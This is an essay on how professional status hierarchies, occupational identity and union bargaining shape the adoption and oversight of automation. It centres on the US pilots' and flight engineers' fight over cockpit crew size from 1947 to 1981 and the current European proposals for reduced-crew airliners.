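# How professional cultures shape the adoption and oversight of autonomous AI

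## Professions, automation and oversight: the background

A profession is an occupation whose members apply abstract knowledge to particular cases and keep outsiders from doing the same work. Medicine and law are the usual examples, and airline flying and military command resemble them in some ways. Members of all these occupations advise designers, write procedures, promote one another and, in some cases, go on strike. When a machine can do part of their job, they therefore affect whether an employer buys it, what the employer uses it for, and who oversees it.

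In automation, a machine does a task that a person used to do, following rules fixed in advance. A simple example is an autopilot that holds a set altitude. An autonomous system chooses its own actions towards a goal for some period without a person directing each step, like a drone that finds its own route around bad weather. Autonomous systems come closer to exercising judgement, which professionals tend to regard as their own contribution.

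### How an occupation comes to control its work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott gave the most influential account of how professions compete for tasks. His central term is jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised claim to control a kind of work. A profession backs its claim with specialised knowledge, which its members use to classify a problem, reason about it and act on it. According to *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people that builds on Abbott, jurisdiction brings status, control of clients and authority over other occupations. Many occupations compete for work, but Abbott argues that professions are distinct because their members can use abstract knowledge to take over new problems and define them as their own work.

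Occupations press these claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. A licensing statute makes a claim enforceable, and public trust helps a profession win such a statute. In the workplace, staffing and habit determine who does what daily, and the result can diverge from what the law provides.

Few professions have sole control of a task, so most disputes end in a limited settlement. The established profession may direct a subordinate group that does part of the work, or it may keep control of the knowledge while others practise. Two professions may divide a task into interdependent parts as equals, or serve different clients. The weakest claim is an advisory right to interpret or partly modify what another profession does in its own field.

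Prescribing medicines, which doctors long kept to themselves, is one example. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, reviewed 124 publications and found seven countries where nurses had gained some right to prescribe, on terms that varied a good deal. An independent nurse prescriber assesses the patient, makes the diagnosis and chooses the drug, and so shares full jurisdiction with doctors, an outcome Abbott considers very rare. A supplementary prescriber takes over only after a doctor has made the diagnosis. Under a patient group direction, as British hospitals call it, a nurse supplies named drugs by following written instructions from a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and the team keeps intellectual control. Doctors remained predominant in most of the countries, but nurses tended to win wider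 rights where reformers aimed to improve efficiency.

New technology can reopen settlements of this kind, because it creates tasks that nobody yet owns and makes old skills less scarce. Professionals do not always resist it. Abbott pointed out that a profession protects its expert standing by handing routine work down to assistants, and a machine can do that work. *The system of professions*, a retrospective review of Abbott's book of the same name, argues that analysts can use his theory to predict where occupations will clash over a task, but not which of them will win.

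### Status hierarchy, occupational identity and union bargaining

"Professional culture" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least three forces that work through different people.

A status hierarchy is the ranking of people or specialties within an organisation or occupation by prestige, which affects pay, promotion and influence. Senior members generally want their own specialty to keep its standing, and they control budgets, postings and the promotion boards that choose who advances. Each of the US armed services, such as the Army and Navy, promotes its own officers and largely chooses its own weapons, so the ranking of specialties inside a service can affect what it buys. The political scientist Stephen Rosen found that substantial military change occurs when senior officers redefine how their service will fight and also open paths to promotion for the young officers who follow them (summarised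 in Small Wars Journal, 2025). The same hierarchy speeds adoption when it offers such a path, but otherwise a lieutenant who takes up a new machine may be giving up a career.

Occupational identity is what members of an occupation think their work essentially is and what they think makes someone good at it. The people who act on it are ordinary practitioners, often with no plan or organisation, who want to keep doing the part of the job they take pride in. Their power is mostly informal. Designers consult them, they train newcomers, and they can leave a device switched off. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Tiger Check* discusses a book in which Steven Fino traces the fighter pilot's self-image to the First World War. Pilots believed that the pilot's unique skill decided the fight, and they resisted technology and tactics that seemed to threaten that self-image.

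Instrument flying is an early case. *The Man in the Machine* (Schultz and Clark, 2020) describes experiments from 1926 in which David Myers, an army flight surgeon, and the pilot William Ocker used a spinning chair to study disorientation. Myers and Ocker concluded that normal human physiology makes pilots lose their bearings in cloud, however skilled they are. Some pilots still regarded instruments as a crutch for the less talented, an idea that took a few years to die out. But Henry "Hap" Arnold, who had learned to fly decades earlier and later commanded the US Army Air Forces, was angry about needless accidents, and in 1937 he wanted to give the "mechanical pilot" a larger role than the human flyer. He was also trying to build an independent air force, so his position gave him reasons to like automation that a squadron pilot did not have.

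In union bargaining, elected union officers negotiate with an employer for their members' jobs, pay, tolerable schedules and safe working conditions. Unions can strike, slow the work down by following every rule to the letter, write crew requirements into contracts, and lobby. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) is the largest pilots' union in the world. The Flight Engineers' International Association represented the crew members who monitored engines and aircraft systems, and fought ALPA for years over who should sit in the airliner's third cockpit seat. Both unions had reason to lobby the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and approves the minimum crew for each type of airliner.

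Fraher (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Quasi-Professional Experts*, surveyed 127 US airline pilots, interviewed 33 of them, and placed pilots between an occupation and a profession. They enjoy trust, autonomy in the air and, in good times, high pay, as doctors do. But they are paid by the hour, learn largely through military service and experience on the job, and go on strike. Their skills are of little use outside aviation, and strict seniority lists tie them to one airline, so they have strong reasons to defend the job they hold.

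Their power to defend it has varied. The Railway Labor Act of 1926, which still governs airline labour relations, allows the federal government to intervene in disputes that threaten air transport. The deregulation of US airlines in 1978 shifted power towards management. After the attacks of September 2001, bankruptcy judges voided union contracts and pilots' pay fell by an average of 56 per cent, according to Fraher. Any claim that a union kept a machine out therefore needs evidence that the union was strong enough to do so at the time.

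The three forces often push the same way, and one pilot may feel all of them at once, but they differ in what would end the objection. Guaranteed jobs or better pay may satisfy a union. A promotion path and a respected title may satisfy people who fear for their rank. These measures do little for someone who thinks a pilot's purpose is to fly by hand.

### Three effects on adoption

Adoption is slowed when an organisation takes up a machine later than it could have, redirected when the organisation uses the machine for tasks or users other than those it suits best, and distorted when the organisation adopts the machine in a worse form than was available.

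Radiologists could slow, redirect or distort a hospital's adoption of software that reads scans reliably. They would slow it by delaying the purchase for five years after evidence has shown that the software works, and redirect it by accepting the software but using it only to sort the appointment queue. They would distort it by having the supplier remove an alert that catches missed tumours because they find the alert insulting.

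Each of these labels depends on a comparison with something that did not happen: an earlier purchase, a better use or a better design. Slowed adoption is probably the easiest to establish, since dates are on record and another hospital may have bought the same product sooner. Distortion is harder to establish because an unwanted alert may really have been a nuisance that produced false alarms, in which case removing it was good engineering.

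### Who oversees, and how well

Oversight means watching a system, judging what it does, and having the power to correct or stop it. A dispute over jurisdiction settles who has that role, but how well they perform it depends on other things, such as their knowledge of the system, the time they have, and their resistance to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it adequately.

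Stephen Barley's well-known 1986 study illustrates the difference. He reported on two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, that had each introduced computed tomography (CT), X-ray imaging that builds pictures of the body in slices. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell his findings in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* and build a mathematical model on them.

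At Suburban, the unit began with a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and they were soon solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists without CT experience began to rotate through the unit, and the technologists had to discreetly teach their superiors. The radiologists, embarrassed and afraid of making a serious mistake, grew hostile and then withdrew to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions. At Urban, only the doctors knew CT. They gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists kept asking for directions, and the doctors took this as a refusal to learn and controlled the work even more closely.

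Doctors outranked technologists at both hospitals. At Suburban, the doctors knew too little to supervise the scanning. At Urban, they knew enough, but the way they supervised kept the technologists from becoming competent. Black and colleagues found that, in their model, the benefits of the new scanner arrive fastest when doctors and technologists have a balance of expertise in operating it. Because the model is a simulation built on two cases, this result is better read as a well-specified hypothesis than as a law.

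Recent AI tools raise the same two questions. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres about software that outlines the healthy organs a radiation beam should spare. Staff were overwhelmingly positive. The software took over a routine part of the work, and the oncologist still approved every outline, so it is clear who oversees the tool. Interviews cannot establish how many faulty outlines the oncologists catch. Measuring that would require counting the errors or deliberately inserting some.

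### Rival explanations, and how to test them

An organisation may decline a machine for reasons unrelated to culture. The machine may cost more than the people it would replace, it may not work well enough yet, or the law may forbid it. The people who object may also be right that it is dangerous.

These explanations are not fully separate from professional power. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper on when organisations replace people with AI, treats licensing in medicine, law and accounting as an added cost of substitution, beyond what a price comparison would suggest. Licensing could be classed as cost or regulation, but professional associations helped create this barrier, so it is worth checking who wrote a rule before treating it as a cause external to the profession.

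The opposite mistake, attributing too much to culture, is at least as common. In *Air Force UAVs*, Ehrhard set out to refute the widespread belief that US Air Force pilots simply blocked drones. In *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, Grant (2020) compared explanations based on usefulness, institutional politics and culture across ten Air Force and Navy programmes, and found that none was enough alone. The services adopted an aircraft when it solved a military problem and had steady funding. Ideas and culture then strengthened or weakened the case for it.

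One way to isolate the effect of culture is to compare two organisations that use the same machine. If price, performance and law are equal and the outcomes still differ, the cause must lie in the organisations. Edmondson (2003), in *Framing for Learning*, notes that some organisations reject innovations that others implement successfully, and that even similar organisations can respond differently to the same technology. But true matches are hard to find. Barley's two hospitals, Suburban and Urban, differed in expertise from the start, whatever their cultures, because only Suburban hired technologists who knew CT. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's study and offered a different interpretation.

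A second check, which needs only one organisation, is to look at when resistance fades. If it fades when the price drops or the machine becomes more reliable, the obstacle was probably cost or immature technology. If it fades when a new commander arrives, a contract expires or the promotion rules change, while the machine stays the same, the obstacle was probably social. At Suburban, the staff changed in the fourth week and control of the work moved with them, although the scanner was the same. These causes are often hard to separate, because a new commander may arrive in the same year as a better machine.

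It also helps to ask whether a group's beliefs follow its interests or the data. This matters most for safety arguments, since a claim about what is safe is often also a claim about who should be in charge. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* documents how doctors and nurses each made knowledge claims to support their own authority in the dispute over prescribing. A convenient belief can still be true, and the people closest to a machine often know its dangers best. But it counts against a group if it demands stronger evidence for machines that threaten its members than for machines that help them, if its members divide according to what they stand to lose, or if its position doesn't change when the accident figures do. By that standard, the pilots who scorned instruments fall somewhere in the middle, because they kept a flattering belief for some years after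 Myers and Ocker had undermined it but eventually gave it up.

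## How unions and airlines fought over the third cockpit seat, 1947–1981

For more than thirty years, American pilots, flight engineers and airlines argued about the crew complement of airliners: whether a third crew member was needed, and whether that person should be a pilot or a mechanic. Some airlines flew the same aircraft with two people while others used three, so the dispute comes closer than most to a matched comparison that would isolate the effect of an occupation's power.

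### A rule based on weight

Flight engineers began as travelling mechanics. In the 1930s Pan American flew to places in Latin America with few repair facilities, so it put a mechanic on board. Domestic airlines mostly kept their mechanics on the ground and flew with two pilots. Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, wrote in the agency's staff magazine, FAA World (1981), that this changed after the Second World War, when airlines brought four-engine aircraft onto domestic routes. Pilots counted the instruments, levers and switches that needed their attention: 188 in the two-engine DC-3, 343 in the four-engine DC-4 and 445 in the DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but Lockheed had given 395 of them to a flight engineer with a separate panel, which left 234 for the pilots. The pilots' union, ALPA, wanted every maker of four-engine airliners to do the same. The airlines replied that devices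 such as automatic carburettors had, if anything, made the pilots' job easier.

After a series of fatal crashes in early 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. On its advice the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then wrote the safety rules, held hearings on crew size. In April 1948 the CAB required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, about 36 tonnes.

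Support for the rule followed commercial interest quite closely. According to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), the only airlines that favoured adding an engineer were Eastern and TWA, which had both already committed to the Lockheed Constellation. Lockheed also sided with the pilots. *Flying the Line Volume II* (Hopkins, 2000), a history published by ALPA itself, attributes this to competition, since Lockheed would lose customers if Douglas could sell a two-pilot aircraft of similar capacity.

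Komons calls the rule odd. A plane's weight is a poor guide to its pilots' workload, which depends on the design of the cockpit. The DC-4 had been in most of the crashes, but at 73,000 pounds it was too light for the rule to apply. The lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the crashes. American Airlines asked the CAB to exempt the DC-6, which was already flying with two pilots and had no engineer's station. The engineer would have to sit in the jump seat, a spare seat behind the pilots, where he could not reach the controls.

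The CAB refused, on the ground that an engineer in the jump seat would still be an extra lookout. Yet it had justified the rule by arguing that an engineer would relieve pilots of burdensome mechanical duties, in an October 1948 explanation quoted in *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958). The engineer could not relieve pilots of those duties on the DC-6. Money was part of the reason for the refusal, since keeping the engineer in the jump seat spared Douglas and the airlines the expense of rebuilding the cockpit. The original worry about workload was justified for the Constellation, however, which did need a third person to fly it.

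### Two unions in one cockpit

The CAB did not specify whether engineers should be pilots or mechanics. Eight airlines followed Pan American and used mechanics, four used pilots who held an engineer's certificate, and United used both. Delta chose pilots because its executives expected trouble if two occupations shared a cockpit. A mechanic could never become a captain, and Delta's president, C. E. Woolman, did not want a man to watch younger colleagues be promoted past him. At Delta the third seat became the first step towards becoming a captain, and everyone in the cockpit belonged to ALPA.

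Elsewhere the engineers had no such place. They had first looked to ALPA as their natural union, but its by-laws admitted only pilots and copilots. ALPA set up a subsidiary union for them, which most engineers shunned. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), to which ALPA belonged, urged it to admit the engineers. ALPA refused again, and in December 1948 the AFL chartered the Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA). The pilots had won the new job by arguing for it on safety grounds, but they lost control of the people who did it because their union would not admit them.

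The two unions clashed openly in 1955, when United decided to hire only pilots as flight engineers. ALPA supported the decision and FEIA went on strike. United broke the strike after 51 days by putting ALPA members in the engineers' seats. Captains on various airlines ordered engineers off the flight deck, and one pilot recalled chalk marks on a cockpit floor that showed who was responsible for what. This hostility probably made the third crew member less helpful than the CAB had intended.

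### Jets and the fourth man

In 1956 ALPA finally opened its membership to anyone who worked on the flight deck. It also resolved that no jet or turboprop should fly unless a qualified pilot occupied every crew station. Komons reads the two decisions as an attempt to take over the engineer's seat and links them to fear of job losses. A Boeing 707 or Douglas DC-8 could do as much work in a given time as three DC-7s or five DC-6s, but each jet needed no more pilots than one of those older planes. Nobody knew whether air travel would grow fast enough to keep everyone employed.

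Eastern Air Lines, which employed about 600 flight engineers, was about to receive its first turbine-powered aircraft and faced demands from both unions at once. FEIA wanted everyone in the third seat to hold a mechanic's licence, and it wanted Eastern to keep engineers on heavy aircraft even if the government stopped requiring them. ALPA wanted pilots in all three seats. President Eisenhower appointed an emergency board to investigate, and Cole and colleagues set out the arguments.

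ALPA argued that jets would fly higher and faster, creating operating problems that required very close coordination, and that a crew could not fully achieve this unless every member was trained as a pilot. It also argued that automatic devices would remove much of the mechanical work in flight while piloting became more demanding, so a third person who could fly would be more useful than one who could repair engines. FEIA answered that a trained mechanic could do preventive maintenance that a pilot could not. Eastern, which had used both kinds of crew on its piston aircraft, testified that mechanics had not produced better or more efficient results than all-pilot crews. This testimony weakens FEIA's claim to a special competence, but it does not show that pilots did the job better.

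The board described the engineer as the pilot's assistant and considered it normal for a skilled craft to have a strong say in its helpers' qualifications. In Abbott's terms, it treated flight engineering as a subordinate jurisdiction within the pilots' own. According to Hopkins, the board's chairman, the arbitrator David Cole, had helped ALPA in 1955, when the Teamsters' union tried to have it expelled from the AFL for raiding other workers' jobs. But a committee of the merged labour federation, the AFL-CIO, came to a similar view in February 1958. It concluded that everyone in the cockpit should belong to one union and saw no reason against a merger. ALPA had by then offered to discuss one, but FEIA declined.

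American Airlines tried to satisfy both sides. Its president, C. R. Smith, did not think flight engineers should lose their jobs, so he gave the third seat on the new jets to the mechanics. ALPA held to its policy. American could not afford a strike that grounded its expensive new jets, so it signed a second contract that put a fourth man, a pilot, in the cockpit. Other airlines that employed mechanics followed. The fourth man sat in the observer's seat and received full pay but had no meaningful duties. Crews called him the "featherbird", after featherbedding, which means paying people for work that nobody needs.

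Removing the fourth crew member from the cockpit took nearly six years of labour disputes and a presidential commission under Nathan Feinsinger. Members of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) crossed the picket lines of the Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA) and took the strikers' seats. By the end, ALPA controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines, and FEIA was much weaker. Cost and safety are poor explanations for the fourth crew member, since he raised costs and ALPA's own safety case called for three pilots. The airlines paid for him because each union was strong enough to ground a jet.

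### The workload rule and the Boeing 737

In April 1965 the FAA, which had taken over the safety rules, dropped the 80,000-pound limit. Under the new rule, a manufacturer proposes a minimum crew and must show that it is sufficient, given each member's workload, their access to the controls and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. By then, designers could automate most of the engineer's tasks or safely give them to the pilots. That year the FAA certified two short-haul jets, the Douglas DC-9 and the British BAC-111, for a crew of two.

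Pilots at Delta, the first airline to fly the DC-9, had already agreed to a two-pilot crew. In 1964 they sent a committee to evaluate the aircraft, and it recommended two pilots. Hopkins reports that after a year of airline flying, the committee's chairman polled the 75 pilots who flew the DC-9, and two of them thought it should have a third pilot. The poll was not neutral, because the chairman was asking about his own recommendation. But the pilots he polled were ALPA members, and supporting a third seat could have meant more jobs for them.

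In November 1966, however, ALPA's national leaders adopted a policy that all future jets must carry three pilots, except stretched versions of twin-jets already in service. The immediate target was the Boeing 737, which the FAA certified for two pilots in December 1967. The leader of United's pilots, ALPA's largest pilot group, knew that the 737 would replace the three-person Boeing 727 on many routes and put junior pilots on furlough, or unpaid layoff.

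ALPA now cites the case in its campaign against airliners with one pilot at the controls. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* states that Boeing required a three-person crew on the first 737s, partly because of ALPA policy, but the FAA certified the aircraft for a crew of two. The third pilot came from labour contracts and arbitration, which settled the matter separately at each airline.

| Airline | How the third pilot left the 737 |
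|---|---|
| Aloha | An arbitrator approved two pilots in 1971 |
| Piedmont | Pilots accepted two in return for higher pay and shorter hours |
| Frontier | Pilots accepted a two-pilot contract in 1976 |
| Wien | Pilots accepted two in 1979, after a 21-month strike |
| United | Pilots ratified a two-pilot contract in August 1981 |
| Western | Still flew with three when United's pilots settled |

After an extended evaluation, arbitrators in United's case found that two pilots should eventually be enough, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. They approved two at Aloha because it flew in light traffic and fair weather, and three at Wien because its conditions were more like United's. Requiring a third pilot was a defensible precaution for a new type of jet in 1970, but the arbitrators' reasoning is a weaker justification for keeping one at United for another eleven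 years.

By then, the third pilot's job had little to do with safety. Komons explains in his second FAA World instalment (1981) that the third pilot on a 737 sat in the jump seat, which the airline had to reserve for FAA inspectors. Because an inspector could claim the seat at any time without notice, airlines could not give the third pilot any duty that the crew depended on.

Piedmont's and Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat in exchange for better terms, as one would expect if the dispute was mainly about bargaining. Wien offered its pilots a similar trade. The company would buy a local airline and make Wien's third pilots captains on small Twin Otters, but the pilots refused, and the strike followed.

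In 1974, as Douglas prepared to introduce a longer DC-9, the Series 50, ALPA's executive board ruled that the plane needed three pilots. The union's larger board of directors, led by DC-9 pilots, overruled the executive board. Henry Duffy, a Delta pilot who later became ALPA's president, recalled that a stricter policy would have driven several pilot groups out of the union. The directors then demanded three pilots on every jet certified after 1 January 1975. The Series 50 and its predecessor looked the same from the pilot's seat, so a difference in workload can't easily explain ALPA's choice of cutoff.

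### The accident record, 1971–1980

The next DC-9, the Super 80, came after that date. It was 40 per cent more fuel-efficient than the 727, and airlines short of money wanted it badly. One estimate put the cost of a third pilot at $200,000 a year for each aircraft, since an airline needed four crews to keep one jet in full use. The FAA certified the Super 80 for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA argued that three would be safer, because the third pilot was a spare, like the duplicate systems that engineers build into an aircraft, but it did not claim that flying with two was unsafe.

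ALPA threatened to stop work nationwide for a day on 2 March 1981. President Reagan's new administration offered an independent review, and ALPA's president, J. J. O'Donnell, promised to accept the result. A task force of three had 120 days to complete the review. The members were Fred Drinkwater of NASA, Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force and John McLucas, who had once run the FAA and was now reviewing its decision. But the staff came largely from NASA and the Air Force, and the group held ten days of public hearings.

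Both sides presented accident statistics, and each chose its categories selectively. Boeing claimed a significant advantage for two-person crews. ALPA grouped turboprops with two-crew jets, which raised the group's accident rate. The FAA excluded accidents to which the crew could not have contributed, but it applied its criteria inconsistently. When McLucas and colleagues reapplied them, they removed another 50 accidents, and the two-crew rate moved from below the three-crew rate to slightly above it. The new difference was not statistically significant.

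They then compiled their own record of 230 accidents to US scheduled passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They classed 74 of these as crew-related because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
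| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

On crew-related accidents, jets with two-person crews look about 16 per cent safer than three-crew jets per departure, but about 65 per cent more dangerous per hour. Both figures cover the same accidents, and the order reverses because two-crew jets flew shorter flights. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives an average flight of about 0.9 hours for two-crew jets (1.46 ÷ 1.58) and about 1.8 hours for three-crew jets (1.73 ÷ 0.96). The rates for all accidents give the same two lengths. A three-crew jet therefore spread the risk of each take-off and landing over roughly twice as many hours, most of them in cruise.

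Most accidents happen near airports, and crew-related ones were most common during take-off and landing. The rate per departure is therefore the better measure of crew performance, and McLucas and colleagues preferred it. But the lower rate per departure for two-crew jets doesn't prove that two-person crews were safer. The rates and totals imply roughly 23 crew-related accidents on two-crew jets and 51 on three-crew jets. Five more such accidents on two-crew jets over ten years would have given them the higher rate per departure.

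The only statistically significant difference was in all accidents per departure, 2.86 versus 6.28. Most of that gap came from the Boeing 747, on which turbulence had injured people in the cabin, and a smaller cockpit crew would not have prevented those injuries. The task force also compared 737s flown by two pilots with 737s flown by three, which removes differences between aircraft types, and found no significant difference. Investigators' files did not show whether crew size had contributed to accidents, because no investigation had considered it.

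McLucas and colleagues found the safety records of two- and three-person crews statistically indistinguishable, and concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe". That conclusion is slightly stronger than the finding, because with so few accidents, a modest benefit from a third crew member could have gone unnoticed. But jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures in about 14 years, so a large benefit would probably have been detected.

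### The evidence for a third pair of eyes

The unions had better evidence in reports of smaller mishaps, which are far more common than accidents. Most of it came from NASA's voluntary reporting system, through which pilots and controllers report hazards and their own errors. The task force looked at near mid-air collisions reported by three-person crews who had noticed the danger in time to take evasive action. In 37 per cent of these cases, the third crew member saw the other aircraft first.

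That is slightly more than an equal share in a crew of three, even though the third seat had a poor view. It doesn't show how many collisions the third person prevented, because the pilots might have seen the other aircraft a moment later, and they might have looked out more in a two-person cockpit. A 1969 study by United and ALPA also found that the third pilot on a 737 spotted more traffic than the other two. McLucas and colleagues gave it little weight because everyone on board knew what was at stake.

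Reports of altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strays from the height assigned by controllers, supported the unions' case more clearly. Of the 282 reports, 149 involved two-engine aircraft, which could have had two or three crew members. The reports did not record crew size, so the analysts inferred it from the narratives in 86 cases and divided the other 63 in proportion to the flights each crew size made. On that basis, two-person crews reported significantly more deviations than three-person crews. Reports of distraction showed a similar pattern.

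The task force still called this inconclusive. Because reporting was voluntary, two-person crews may have made more errors or only reported more of them. Nobody verified the reports, and the crew size was partly guesswork. The difference also did not appear in accidents or in violations of FAA rules. This last objection is the weakest, since accidents are too rare to reliably reveal a difference in everyday errors. The reports are a reasonable sign that a third person caught some mistakes, but they cannot show how many, or whether better procedures would also have caught them.

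Other evidence pointed in different directions:

- In 12 approach and landing accidents with three-person crews, the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation only twice.
- Near mid-air collisions per million departures were more frequent with three crew (25.17) than with two (15.09). Per million hours the order reversed, to 15.19 and 16.02, for the same reason as in the accident table.
- Between 1962 and 1980 there were 84 known cases in which a crew member became incapacitated in flight. None led to a fatal accident, with either crew size.

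### Self-interest and habit

McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that the unions cared only about jobs and the airlines only about profit. They argued that pilots lose their jobs if unnecessary costs ruin their employer, that airlines lose passengers if their aircraft crash, and that executives and their families fly too. This is a fair reason to doubt the cruder accusations, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, because an extra job is a certain and immediate benefit while an airline's ruin is a distant possibility.

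In conversation with individual pilots, they also noticed that those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two people were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to see no difference. The report gives no numbers for this, and familiarity is hard to separate from self-interest, since pilots at an airline with three-person crews had more jobs to lose. But familiarity could explain why people with the same training sincerely disagreed, such as a Delta pilot who trusted a crew of two and a United pilot who did not.

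Safety alone does not easily explain some of the unions' positions. ALPA and FEIA wanted a third person to watch for traffic, yet they supported a cockpit in which the engineer sat sideways at a panel, away from the best view. They called the skies hostile but raised no concern about the crews of other new aircraft, such as the DHC-7 turboprop, that would fly in the same traffic. The unions appear to have held the aircraft that threatened the most jobs to a higher standard of evidence. However, ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary if conditions improved.

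The task force reported in July 1981 that two pilots could fly the Super 80 safely and that a third would not be justified on safety grounds. It expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, if they passed certification. ALPA's leaders accepted the verdict, as they had promised. Even United's pilots, who had led the opposition, accepted it. On 13 August they ratified a contract that allowed two pilots on the 737 and whatever crew the FAA approved on the 767.

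FAA World attributes the change partly to the task force and partly to money. Deregulation in 1978 had exposed United to competitors that flew the 737 with two pilots, and an official of its pilots' union said that the third crew member put them in "a very unfavorable competitive position". The ruin that McLucas and colleagues described was now closer, while the 737, which had been flying for more than a decade, was no easier to operate than before.

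### What the dispute delayed and what it improved

The unions slowed the reduction in crew but did not keep automation out of the cockpit. Airlines bought the new jets, with their automatic systems, and the unions secured an extra crew member in some cockpits. United flew the 737 with three pilots for more than thirteen years after the FAA had certified it for two, while Aloha stopped using a third pilot ten years before United did. Price, technology and federal law were much the same for both airlines, so most of that gap must come from local conditions and bargaining. The delay was smaller across the industry as a whole, where two-crew aircraft made 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures by 1980.

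The dispute may have delayed two-crew operation of the next generation of airliners by a few months. Boeing planned to certify the 767 with three crew in July 1982 and with two in February 1983. The dispute is the most likely reason the three-crew version came first, though McLucas and colleagues do not give a reason.

The clearest distortion was the jump seat, where airlines flying the DC-6, the early jets and the 737 put an additional crew member who could do almost nothing but still had to be paid. If a third person was worth having, it would have been better to give them a proper station with real duties, which the Constellation had shown was possible. The 80,000-pound rule may also have distorted aircraft design. Hopkins notes that Douglas first listed the DC-9 at 78,500 pounds and that the production aircraft weighed well over 80,000. He suspects a ruse to avoid the third crew member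 but admits that nobody can now be sure.

The unions' pressure also brought some safety gains, mostly in how the FAA tests aircraft. Before it certified the Super 80, the FAA had pilots fly a simulated airline schedule for several days, with staged equipment failures, bad weather and busy airports. The FAA and Douglas took many of the test conditions from scenarios ALPA had written. The FAA at first refused ALPA's demand for a more open certification process, but later agreed to publish in advance the basis for certifying the 757 and 767 so that outsiders could comment.

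Several of the task force's recommendations addressed pilots' complaints from the hearings. The task force wanted airline pilots to join the FAA's certification teams, which had relied on test pilots. It also wanted the FAA to test combinations of failures. Airlines may legally dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of order, and pilots had pointed out that the broken item might be the device that had justified a smaller crew. Other recommendations dealt with collision warnings, cockpit distractions and stronger legal protection for pilots who report their own errors. None of these measures required a third pilot, and they would benefit a crew of any size.

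ALPA was also right that Douglas's method of measuring workload was incomplete. Douglas had mainly listed each visible task and the time it took, which left out monitoring, stress and thought. McLucas and colleagues accepted the result because no validated alternative existed in 1980. They expected the pilot's role to change significantly over the next twenty years, and they asked the FAA and NASA to find better ways of measuring workload before it did.

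## The present dispute over airliners with one pilot at the controls

In 1981 both sides could argue from accident records, but no such records exist for airliners with one pilot at the controls. European rules require two pilots on every jet in commercial service and allow a single pilot only on certain turboprops. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulators, and the outcome of the dispute depends heavily on which side has to prove its case.

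### What manufacturers have proposed

Manufacturers have proposed two forms of reduced-crew operations to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts operating rules. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly the entire route. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, which draws on a Reuters report, describes an eMCO plan from Airbus and Dassault with a target date of 2027. Andrea Boiardi, a manager at EASA, told Reuters that an earlier industry proposal, for fully single-pilot flying by 2030, was "absolutely not realistic".

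eMCO extends something pilots already do. Under a practice called controlled rest, one pilot may nap in the cockpit seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest in turns. An eMCO segment would last two to two and a half hours, and an airline could send out some of those long flights with only two pilots.

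Flying with one pilot at the controls would require more automation. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assume that the autopilot stays on throughout, that the aircraft avoids other traffic automatically, and that it starts an emergency descent if the cabin loses pressure. The aircraft would also have to detect if the pilot at the controls fell ill, wake the resting pilot, and fly safely until that pilot took over. EASA lists help from the ground as another way to make up for the missing pilot. Single-pilot operations would depend on it much more heavily. If the only pilot on board fell ill, either the aircraft would have to land itself or someone on the ground would have to take control.

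### The simulator experiments

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres and the consultancy Deep Blue to study whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

For the larger experiment, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In one, a passenger's illness worsened over the Atlantic, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The captain was always the pilot resting. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report that in 8 of the 18 runs the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. Four crews chose a different airport once the captain was back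 on duty. One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because this set off a second warning. Three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failures between 8 and 10, close to the limit.

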